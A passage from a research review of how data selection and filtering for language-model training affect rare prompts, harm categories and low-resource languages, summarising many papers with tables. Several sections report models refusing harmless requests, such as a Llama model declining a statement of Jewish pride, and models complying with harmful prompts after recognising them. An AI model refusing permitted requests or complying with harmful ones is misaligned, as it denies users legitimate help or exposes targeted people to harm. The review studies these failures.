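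More data helped every selector but didn't change their ranking much. On a combined long-term score, gradient selection with half of the data did about as well as random selection with a tenth of it (0.55 against 0.54). The harm was greatest when the next stage had little in common with the current one, such as code after mathematics, but the loss and gradient selectors could help when neighbouring stages shared many skills.

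These results are less reliable than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues refer to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and an "intended implementation", and they list datasets that could serve for each stage without clearly stating which ones they used. They also report a "myopia gap", based on how far a selector's rank changes between the current stage and the long run. Random selection moves from seventh of seven to fourth, which should give a gap of 3/6, or 0.5, but the table gives 0.12. The idea is plausible, but another team needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the numbers.

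### Prompts that give no signal

In reinforcement learning, a prompt's usefulness depends on how often the model already succeeds. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common method. The model writes G responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward r, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 responses is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

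*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance of this for a prompt that the model solves with probability p:

P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

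When the model makes 16 attempts per visit, a request it gets right 1% of the time provides a signal on only about one visit in seven, compared with nearly every visit for a request it gets right 30% of the time.

Many training systems skip prompts whose attempts all earn the same reward and replace them with others in the batch. The skipped prompts would have contributed almost nothing to training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a small model had always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. When the model trained on them, the reward signal vanished, and the main remaining influence was a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point.

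Even so, one kind of request can have much less influence than the developer intended. Suppose that half of the prompts are common requests and half are unusual ones, and that 80% of the common prompts give a signal but only 20% of the unusual ones do. After the system replaces the skipped prompts, common requests make up 80% of the batch. The imbalance would exist without skipping, because the same prompts would stay in the batch and contribute nothing. But the refilled batch can mislead a developer into thinking that every prompt had an equal chance.

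*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the weight of a struggling task doesn't fix its poor performance if most of its prompts give no training signal. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, also can't use the GRPO loss to tell which task needs help, because that loss can be zero both for a task the model always fails and for one it always gets right.

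The method sets task weights from the rewards and from how fast each task is improving, then keeps drawing prompts until each task has its intended share of those that provide a training signal. In tests on puzzles, mathematics and science questions with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on the weakest task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO. The gain was 6 points over DAPO, a version of GRPO that skips and replaces prompts without a signal. Applying the method to unusual requests would require labels that identify them.

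### Skipping a prompt once or removing it for good

The system can return to a skipped prompt once the model has improved, but not to one it has permanently removed. A run of failures is weak evidence that the model will never succeed on a prompt. As the table shows, a model that succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model repeatedly on the same 1,024 prompts. In two continuations from the same checkpoint, about 120 prompts went from having no correct attempt to having at least one. But 103 to 116 prompts went from having at least one to having none, so much of the change was probably due to chance in sampling. A filter that removed every prompt without a correct attempt would have discarded many that the model could sometimes solve.

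Failed attempts may also contain useful information. Zhu and colleagues found that the model tended to be more uncertain at the start of its failed answers when a prompt was close to becoming solvable. They used this pattern to rank failures and train on groups of attempts that were all wrong. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts rose by 10.0 percentage points on one mathematics competition and 6.6 on another.

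*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares temporary and permanent filtering most directly. One method rechecked prompts at every step, and another filtered them once before training. A third, GRESO, chose prompts using reward records that it updated during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Fresh check at every step | Filter once before training | GRESO |
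|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.4% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 60.9% | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.1% | 24.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.1% | 50.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 57.8% | 51.6% | 58.6% |

Filtering once gave the lowest accuracy for all five models. It used only about half as many attempts as checking at every step, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because GRESO used the same number as the one-time filter and nearly matched the step-by-step check. The one-time filter probably did worse because it never updated its choices as the prompts' usefulness changed during training. Wu and colleagues saw many prompts move between high, low and zero usefulness over 500 steps. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing hard prompts from that of keeping prompts that had become too easy.

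Permanently removing easy prompts carries a different risk. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) lets a prompt that is too hard come back later, but permanently drops any prompt that the model gets right in more than 80% of its attempts, which means seven or eight out of eight. A prompt with a true success rate of 60% would be dropped about 11% of the time on each visit. If the model later forgets how to handle that request, training offers no correction. The method had the highest mean score of the five compared, so the rule did no visible damage on average, but rare kinds of request have fewer similar prompts left to prevent forgetting.

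*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters its data in stages, using the starting model for one part and checkpoints from later in training for the rest, so the later selections reflect what the model can do by then.

### Hard prompts and broken ones

Developers have a reasonable case for removing prompts that always fail, because many of them are faulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks in which a model repairs software and automated tests check the repair. In 68.8% of the groups where every attempt earned zero, the task had tests that wrongly reject good repairs. When the researchers switched off the faulty checks and regraded 3,613 failed attempts on those tasks, 706 passed. Correcting the tests would have kept the tasks and given the model accurate rewards.

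Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, removed such prompts permanently while building a training set in six fields. They ran a weak and a strong model 16 times on each prompt, then applied three rules:

- Discard prompts that the strong model always fails, since these are often ambiguous, mislabelled or impossible without tools.
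- Discard prompts that the weak model solves at least 15 times.
- Discard prompts on which the weak model does better than the strong one, which usually points to a wrong answer key.

Mathematics and science had additional rules. The table shows what the whole difficulty filter did to each field.

| Field | Prompts before | Prompts after | Retention rate | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
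| Mathematics | 118,200 | 54,400 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Code | 23,700 | 18,100 | 76% | 1.74 |
| Science | 31,700 | 3,600 | 11% | 0.26 |
| Logic | 13,600 | 6,300 | 46% | 1.06 |
| Simulation | 12,100 | 3,700 | 31% | 0.70 |
| Tables | 10,300 | 6,100 | 59% | 1.35 |

Science prompts fell from 15% of the data to 4%. Their answers are often open-ended, so a small model graded them. Cheng and colleagues didn't fully trust the model's grades, so they kept a science prompt only if the strong model's success rate was at least 50 percentage points above the weak model's. Prompts can therefore be removed because their answers are hard to check automatically, even if they would be worth learning from. This could easily affect unusual requests, which are less likely to have a standard answer or a well-tested grader.

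Removing prompts from a field does less harm if the model can improve in that field by training on others. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other fields readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with prompts from the same field, probably because the model had seen less of such material in pretraining. Simulation prompts ask the model to predict what a program will do without running it. Losing 69% of those prompts could therefore matter more than the larger cut to science.

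Filtering prompts by difficulty can improve a model in the filtered subject and make it worse in another. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on all of the mathematics prompts and another on only the harder ones that passed the filter. With the filter, accuracy on AIME24, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, a gain of less than two of the 30 problems. Accuracy on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%, or about 15 of the 164 problems, a loss that a developer testing only mathematics would have missed. Results on harder tests outside mathematics changed little or improved.

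The average benefit of a strict pass-rate filter can be small. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared training on all prompts with training on three filtered sets: only easy prompts, only hard prompts that the model sometimes solved, and all prompts that the model sometimes but not always solved. Average scores ranged from 59.44 for easy prompts to 60.74 for hard ones, with unfiltered data in between. If those figures are typical, a developer can keep rare prompts with little loss in average performance, although attempts on prompts that provide no training signal still cost money.

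### Open-ended requests

Pass-rate filters began with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but developers now use them on open-ended requests too. *VeriGraph* (2026) makes eight attempts at each data-analysis prompt and keeps the prompt if 10% to 80% of them pass. For open-ended tasks, an attempt passes if another model scores it high enough against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The filter excludes a prompt if all eight attempts fail, which would happen about two-thirds of the time for a prompt with a 5% success rate.

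*QUBRIC* (2026) uses a narrower band of 20% to 50% and tests two alternatives.

| Pass rates kept | Examples | Creative requests | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

On creative requests, moving to the harder band removed most of the benefit of training. But that band contained fewer than half as many examples, so the result doesn't show that the model learns less from harder requests. The best band also depended on the test, since the model did slightly better on legal tasks when trained on easier examples.

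When answers are graded with a rubric, a low pass rate can mean that the rubric doesn't suit the request. If someone asks for a sonnet without the letter E and the rubric rewards rich vocabulary, good attempts may score badly. The filter would then treat the prompt like one the model can't answer. None of these papers checks how often this happens.

### When filtering favours the tail

Some filters push training towards rare cases. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out demonstrations that the model has already learned, so training concentrates on those it still predicts poorly.

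1. Before training, record the model's average loss per token on every demonstration.
2. At each training step, draw a batch and measure the losses again.
3. Leave out a chosen fraction of the batch, starting with the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most since the beginning.
4. Train on the rest.

This is another form of skipping, because a demonstration that the method leaves out of one batch stays in the dataset.

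Comparing the loss with its starting value preserves some of what the model knew before training. Suppose a model initially gives one good answer a probability of 10% and another good answer 1%. A filter with a fixed cutoff of 20% would keep training the model on both answers until each reached 20%. A filter that stops once a probability has tripled would leave them at 30% and 3%, so the first would still be ten times as likely as the second. Malladi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the relative rule can always be tuned to cover good answers at least as well as ordinary training or the best fixed cutoff.

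The first experiment is a simplified version of a minority problem. A small model had to find a path through a graph, and the rewarded path followed one pattern in most of the training data and another in a minority of it. Ordinary training gave the best accuracy on a single attempt, but more attempts hardly helped because the model had largely stopped producing the minority path. With filtering, the model could still produce both paths, so its chance of at least one success in eight attempts was much higher, although its single-attempt accuracy was lower.

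Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets. They compared TailSFT with ordinary training in 18 combinations of dataset and test. The main measure was pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. TailSFT improved pass@16 in 15 combinations. The largest gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. In the other three combinations, pass@16 fell by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Changes in single-attempt accuracy ranged from −2.8 to +9.0 points.

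A higher pass@16 helps reinforcement learning, which needs an occasional success to learn from, but it doesn't directly help most users, who see only one answer. With four attempts per prompt, as in the main experiments, increasing a model's success rate from 1% to 3% raises its chance of producing at least one correct answer to reinforce from 4% to 11%.

After reinforcement learning, the models that started from TailSFT had higher single-attempt accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the coding comparison with the largest gain, the TailSFT model was slightly less accurate before reinforcement learning (51.4% against 53.0%) but more accurate afterward (73.5% against 69.6%), so a developer who chose between the two models by their earlier accuracy would have picked the one that ended up weaker.

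TailSFT helped most reliably where ordinary training had damaged the model's existing abilities. To measure the damage, Malladi and colleagues took problems that the original model sometimes solved and estimated how ordinary training changed the chance of success in 16 attempts (pass@16). They then divided the total losses by the total gains. The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 combinations. In ten of those 11, TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems, and in the other it left pass@16 essentially unchanged.

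Loss selectors also favour demonstrations that the model predicts badly, but they leave out more than TailSFT does, which may explain their worse results. A loss selector with a 10% budget trains only on the worst-predicted demonstrations, many of which may be odd or mislabelled, whereas TailSFT keeps an ordinary demonstration in training until the model has made progress on it. Wrong answers could still be a problem for TailSFT, because the model may be slow to fit them and they would then stay in training longest. The experiments also used only mathematics and code, and Malladi and colleagues didn't measure refusals or sycophancy, both of which got worse when Zeng and colleagues selected by loss.

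## Are rare harm scenarios still covered after safety data are cut down?

A small set of safety data may contain few or no examples of an uncommon danger. Developers still have good reasons to keep the set small, since training then costs less and large safety sets can make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Small sets with good averages

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after removing duplicates. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a response to each request under a written policy for its category. GPT-4o graded each response for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full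 marks on all three.

To get from 2,368 to 1,000, Wang and colleagues gave each example x a discard score:

P(x) = p_s(x) × p_c(x) if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise

Here p_s is the share of the remaining data that comes from the same source as the example, and p_c is the share in the same category. The method removes the example with the highest score, recalculates and repeats. An example from a category with a 30% share and a source with a 20% share scores 0.06. An example from a category with a 3% share scores zero, even if it comes from the largest source, so the method keeps it.

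This rule protects small categories only in the second cut. The first cut kept 5.8% of the examples and had no quota for any category. At that average rate, a category with 200 requests would have about 12 left, or six if GPT-4o gave full marks half as often in that category. The second cut can't restore the lost requests. Wang and colleagues compared category shares before and after filtering and concluded that diversity hadn't fallen, but they compared only eight broad categories. Criminal behaviour could keep its share of the data even if every example of one kind of crime were removed.

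For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of safe responses across four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. The main results give one figure per safety test, with no breakdown by harm category.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used even less of their data. They noticed that some reasoning models seem to recognise a harmful request while thinking about it but then comply. To measure this, they trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the model's internal state at each point in its reasoning, how likely it was to refuse. An example's selection score is

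|average refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end|

If an example's refusal score drops from around 0.9 to 0.2, the example scores 0.7. The method trains only on the examples with the largest drops. According to the abstract, 1.7% of the safety data was enough to match the usual gains, but the introduction gives the figure as 1.3%. Attack success, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response, fell below 5% on tests of direct harmful requests. These figures are also averages over whole tests.

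This score could easily miss unfamiliar harms. If a model doesn't detect a rare danger at all, its refusal score might be 0.1 throughout. The drop would be zero, so the selector would skip an example the model badly needs.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, aimed for coverage directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as biological weapons or copyright. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active more often in safety prompts than in ordinary ones. The selector repeatedly picks the prompt with the highest value of

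(safety features not yet covered) / (number of words)

Each feature needs to be covered only once, so a rare harm counts as much as a common one if the autoencoder has a feature for it. But one example may be too few to teach the model anything general about that harm.

Li and colleagues picked 1,200 harmful prompts this way and combined them with 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful. They compared this mix with two larger datasets and with random subsets of the same size. The table shows the published results, averaged separately over the safety tests and over five tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

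| Training data | Unsafe responses, Llama 3.1 | Harmless requests refused, Llama 3.1 | Unsafe responses, Qwen3.5 | Harmless requests refused, Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected mix, 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
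| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Cutting a dataset at random sometimes barely changed the number of unsafe responses and sometimes raised it a lot. Qwen3.5 gave about as many unsafe responses after training on 2,400 WildJailbreak examples as after training on all 262,000. With TRIDENT-Edge, it gave nearly twice as many after training on a random subset as after training on the whole dataset.

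The selected mix gave the best balance between safety and over-refusal, mostly because models trained on it refused far fewer harmless requests. They were no safer than models trained on a random subset of TRIDENT-Edge, the source of the mix's harmful prompts. On one test of direct harmful requests, Qwen3.5 gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time after training on the mix and 3.9% after training on the random subset. The mix contained half as many harmful prompts as the random subset, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the selection itself helped or hurt.

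Li and colleagues also report results for each test but not for each kind of harm, so the average could hide a serious failure on a rare harm, as it can with image classes. Reporting each kind of harm separately would help only if the test had enough prompts. One of the tests that Wang and colleagues used has 313 prompts, so a harm that made up 2% of it would have about six prompts.

### Where training coverage is thin

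*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports results by kind of harm. After the filtering described earlier, which kept 10,931 preference pairs, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort every training prompt and every prompt in three safety tests into categories. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts.

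The experiments used three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without built-in safeguards. The baseline was ordinary direct preference optimisation with the pairs in random order. The new method, Staged-Competence, uses the same pairs in a different order.

1. Have the starting model answer each prompt, and score the pair by how much closer that answer is to the safe response than to the unsafe one.
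2. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three equal groups.
3. Train on each group in turn, beginning with its easiest pairs and gradually making the harder ones available.
4. After each group, use the newly trained model as the reference model for the next.

The score in the first step is a difference between two similarities:

m = cos(own answer, safe response) − cos(own answer, unsafe response)

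A pair with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.3 and comes early, while one with 0.4 and 0.7 scores −0.3 and comes late. This method keeps every pair, whereas many selectors would use such a score to decide which ones to drop.

The table shows harmful responses for a selection of categories, combined over the three models.

| Kind of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, random order | Harmful responses, staged | Share of test prompts |
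|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 17.3% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% | 24.8% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% | 3.2% |
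| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% | 38.6% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% | 61.3% |

With random ordering, models gave harmful responses nearly twice as often in the rare categories as in the common ones. Staged training cut the rate by almost the same proportion in both, 75% in the rare categories and 73% in the common ones. In percentage points, the cut was larger in the rare categories (22.2 versus 12.1), which the paper presents as the largest gain where coverage is lowest.

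The common group also includes a catch-all category for prompts that don't fit elsewhere or aren't clearly harmful. It makes up 10.6% of the training data and has the highest rate of harmful responses, 51.8% with random ordering and 32.1% with staged training. If this category is excluded, staged training cuts the common categories' rate from 13.8% to 2.3%, a drop of 84%. The rate for rare categories then goes from about twice the common rate to more than three times it. Staged training made the models much safer against rare harms, but it didn't clearly close the gap between rare and common categories.

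The gap doesn't prove that thin coverage causes harmful responses, because categories also differ in how hard they are to recognise. For example, it may be less obvious that a model should decline to give professional advice than that it should refuse to help with an assault. But excluding professional advice and political campaigning, another borderline category, lowers the rare group's rate under random ordering only from 29.7% to 26.7%.

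Child sexual abuse is a clear exception, since the models never gave a harmful response to its test prompts even though it had the smallest share of training prompts. They may have learned enough about this harm before the experiment, or a few dozen examples may be enough for a harm that is easy to recognise. A small share of the data is therefore a reason to test a category, but it is a poor predictor of the result.

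It is also unclear whether filtering caused the thin coverage. The filter kept 12% of the original pairs, but the paper reports category shares only for the filtered data, so malware may have made up 2.1% of the prompts before filtering too.

### What happened when the safety data shrank

The same researchers also directly tested using less data. They randomly sampled half or three quarters of the pairs from each difficulty group, then applied staged training. The table averages harmful responses over the three safety tests, with one run per setting.

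| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, random order | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| All pairs, staged | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| 75% of pairs, staged | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| 50% of pairs, staged | 12.3% | 46.0% |

Halving the safety data made almost no difference to Llama but raised Qwen's rate of harmful responses more than tenfold. The sampling was random within each difficulty group, so the increase came from having less data, not from a score that selectively removed examples of rare harms. A score that did remove them selectively could do further damage.

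A routine check on held-out preference pairs would have given little warning, because Qwen's accuracy at ranking the safe response above the unsafe one fell only from 89.6% to 84.4%. Those pairs came from the same mix as the training data, where rare categories are a small share, while the safety tests contained many more prompts of those kinds. The results don't show which categories got worse, so poor coverage of rare categories is a plausible but unproven explanation.

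Qwen fared much better with a larger dataset of about 36,000 training pairs from another source. Its responses were harmful 23.2% of the time with all the data and 24.4% with half. That dataset has nearly ten pairs for each prompt, so random halving has only about a one in a thousand chance of removing all of a given prompt's pairs, whereas halving a dataset with one pair per prompt removes half of the situations it covers.

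A model's earlier training also matters, because thin coverage is most dangerous when the examples have to teach safe behaviour from scratch. The researchers repeated the main experiment with the ordinary releases of the three models, which had already been through their developers' safety training. With random ordering, these models gave harmful responses to no more than 6.7% of the prompts in any test.

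### Removing examples to make a model safer

Selection can also aim to improve safety by removing ordinary-looking examples that make a model less safe. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 demonstrations. Their method resembles LESS with the goal reversed. It uses 43,469 unsafe responses as targets and removes the 20% of demonstrations whose parameter updates match those targets most closely. The researchers call the remaining data SafeTulu.

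A small model with 0.6 billion parameters was enough to score the examples. To save time, the scoring used only the updates to the model's last four blocks of layers. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

The filtered data made models harder to attack. Compared with removing a random 20% of the data, SafeTulu lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 52.0% to 37.0% for a small Qwen model, from 40.0% to 30.3% for a small Llama model and from 48.0% to 41.3% for a small Olmo model. Attack success also fell for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 9.7% to 7.0%. Over-refusal stayed close to the level seen with the full dataset, unlike in the quality-selection experiment described earlier.

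All six authors list an affiliation with DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works. They released the filtered dataset, which makes it easier for others to check the result.

Reddy and colleagues also report how much of each part of Tulu 3 the filter removed. The next table compares the filter with a language model that graded examples for unsafe content and removed the same total amount. The enrichment ratios follow from the removal rates.

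| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient filter | Enrichment ratio | Removed by AI judge | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya (multilingual instructions) | 11.7% | 1.10 | 19.2% | 1.01 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 18.7% | 1.02 | 28.2% | 0.90 |
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 7.9% | 1.15 | 15.4% | 1.06 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 39.4% | 0.76 | 32.8% | 0.84 |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 41.0% | 0.74 | 44.3% | 0.70 |
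| OpenAssistant and very small sources | 35.8% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.99 |

The gradient filter kept an above-average share of multilingual data. In Aya, it removed English examples at 1.73 times the dataset's overall rate, or about 20% of the English examples and 11% of the others. In WildChat, it removed roughly 5% to 12% of the conversations in each major language other than English. These figures don't cover the smallest languages individually, so a few of those languages could have lost much more.

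A low removal rate in a language may be bad for its speakers, because the filter may be missing unsafe examples. This could happen if the unsafe responses used as targets are mostly in English, since unsafe examples in other languages may produce different updates. Reddy and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Tulu 3's data were very clean to begin with.

The capability tests cover general knowledge, following instructions, programming, mathematics and medicine, but none is multilingual. If the model had become worse at answering questions in Yoruba, the reported scores would not show it.

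The two safety sets lost about 40% of their examples, twice the average rate. In one published example, the filter removed a one-sentence refusal and kept one that suggested a lawful alternative. In WildJailbreak, the removed examples were 21% shorter than those the filter kept. The filter may therefore have removed mostly the less informative refusals, which would fit the improvement in overall safety.

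Rare harms could still lose coverage. If WildJailbreak contained ten examples of an uncommon danger, the filter would leave six at its average removal rate for that set, while random removal would leave eight. If those ten examples resembled the unsafe targets especially closely, the filter could remove all of them. Reddy and colleagues tested only general safety and say they didn't test specific harms.

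The benefit also disappears if the filter removes too much. For the small Llama model, attack success fell from 38.0% with all the data to 30.3% with 20% removed, then rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. The AI judge's best result came earlier, at 10% removed. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a filter that removes more than a certain amount starts to remove examples that support safety. Their figures don't show which harms the model stops recognising first.

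### Uneven protection between groups of people

Safety gaps also affect the people whom harmful content targets. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they went along with hateful ones. The two failures were almost unrelated across models (correlation −0.03), so a high refusal rate is very weak evidence that a model resists harmful requests.

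The paper's detailed results don't support its main claim that models generally protect prominent racial and religious groups well but leave people with disabilities more exposed. A disability group clearly fared worst in only one model, Airavata, which is built for Indian languages and complied with 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability. One DeepSeek model did best on mental disability, at 0.05%, and worst on prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%.

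Such small differences also depend heavily on which judge is used. Two AI judges largely agreed on refusals, but for one Llama model, one judge put the rate of harmful responses at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a gap larger than most of the differences between groups.

The evidence of uneven over-refusal is stronger. The same Llama model refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in the main test of hateful language, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. Another Llama model refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

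Al Hasan and Biswas think safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly prominent groups. They acknowledge they can't verify this from the models' behaviour, and they didn't examine any training data. The same behaviour could result from a dataset that never covered a group, a filter that removed the relevant examples, or a later stage of training. They also tested all the models only in English, even those built for speakers of other languages.

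### Data that nobody collected

If a developer has no Hausa examples about self-harm even before filtering, quotas and importance weights can't help. Someone has to write or translate new ones, or generate them from templates.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They sorted the examples into six kinds of harm and recorded whether people had written each example in its language or translated it from another.

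| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Translated and adapted | Original and translated |
| Extremism | None | Original, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Translated and adapted | Original and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Original | Translated |

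The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the gaps. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers built a dataset around an election, while French has only translations. But neither African language has original data on self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss these topics in indirect or local expressions that a translation from English would miss.

Many of these datasets contain test prompts or posts labelled for hate speech, not examples for training a chatbot. The table therefore describes the public material available to a developer. Companies may have private data that fill some of the gaps.

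Collected data may never reach developers. The paper for one Hausa dataset describes 986 prompts, but the public release contains 300. Another dataset was announced but never released. Swahili appears to have more data than it does, because four of its datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. Merging them and removing duplicates will sharply reduce the total, but little unique data will be lost.

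Poor translation can cause a quality filter to remove a language's data. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that used the same process to translate data into Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum quality score of 70. Conversations scored above 93 in both languages. Policy documents scored 93.3 in Swahili but 66.4 in Hausa, and the project released the Hausa documents anyway. A developer who enforced the minimum would keep the Swahili documents and delete the Hausa ones. The deletion might be justified, but it would leave a gap in the Hausa data unless someone improved the translation.

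These gaps would matter less if safety training in English carried over to other languages. Onuoha and colleagues cite a small study, with 14 prompts in each language, in which a model refused about 90% of harmful English prompts but only about 40% of harmful Hausa prompts. They also cite a 2026 study of commercial models in which simple translated requests mostly no longer produced harmful responses, but longer conversations in languages with little data still did 42% to 71% of the time.

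Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They wrote or translated harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and recorded the models' internal states as they read them. In English, subtracting the average state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, r_en, that earlier research has linked to refusal. Doing the same in another language gives r_other. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

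100 × (r_en · r_other) / (r_en · r_en)

For instance, if r_en is (4, 0) and r_other is (1, 3), the retained share is 4/16, or 25%. The other language separates harmful from safe prompts quite strongly, but mostly in a different direction.

In the main results, the retained share for translated prompts was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations, and negative in six of them. Swahili in a Llama model was the exception, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture changed little, so the main difficulty seems to be the language rather than the cultural references.

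These measurements don't show how often the models refused. A model could recognise harm in Twi through a different internal direction and still respond safely. English is the only widely used language in the study, so the results can't show whether French, for example, would retain much more. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier work in which English safety training improved refusals in other languages, though mostly in languages with more data and on literal translations.

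If the transfer is as weak as these measurements suggest, thousands of English refusals may not make up for a few missing ones in Hausa. Keeping general multilingual data wouldn't solve this either. SafeTulu retained 88% of the Aya instructions, but those mostly teach a model to answer ordinary requests in many languages rather than to refuse harmful ones.

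## How can harm to a rare group be detected and traced to data selection?

Developers usually judge a selected dataset by the average score of the model they train on it, and a rare group hardly affects that average. If 1% of test prompts come from speakers of one language, and selection cuts the model's accuracy on those prompts from 80% to 40%, the average falls by only 0.4 points. A gain of about 0.4 points for everyone else would offset that drop.

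Ordinary variation between training runs is about as large as a 0.4-point fall in a test score. Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data gives different results if the random seed changes, because the seed sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. In one set-up in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), scores on individual tests had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs. Averages over many tests can be steadier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a ten-test average had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points when the last tenth of pretraining used different data. A 0.4-point fall in that average would stand out, but the developer still wouldn't know which users it affected.

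Safety results can vary much more. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed.

### How many prompts a group needs

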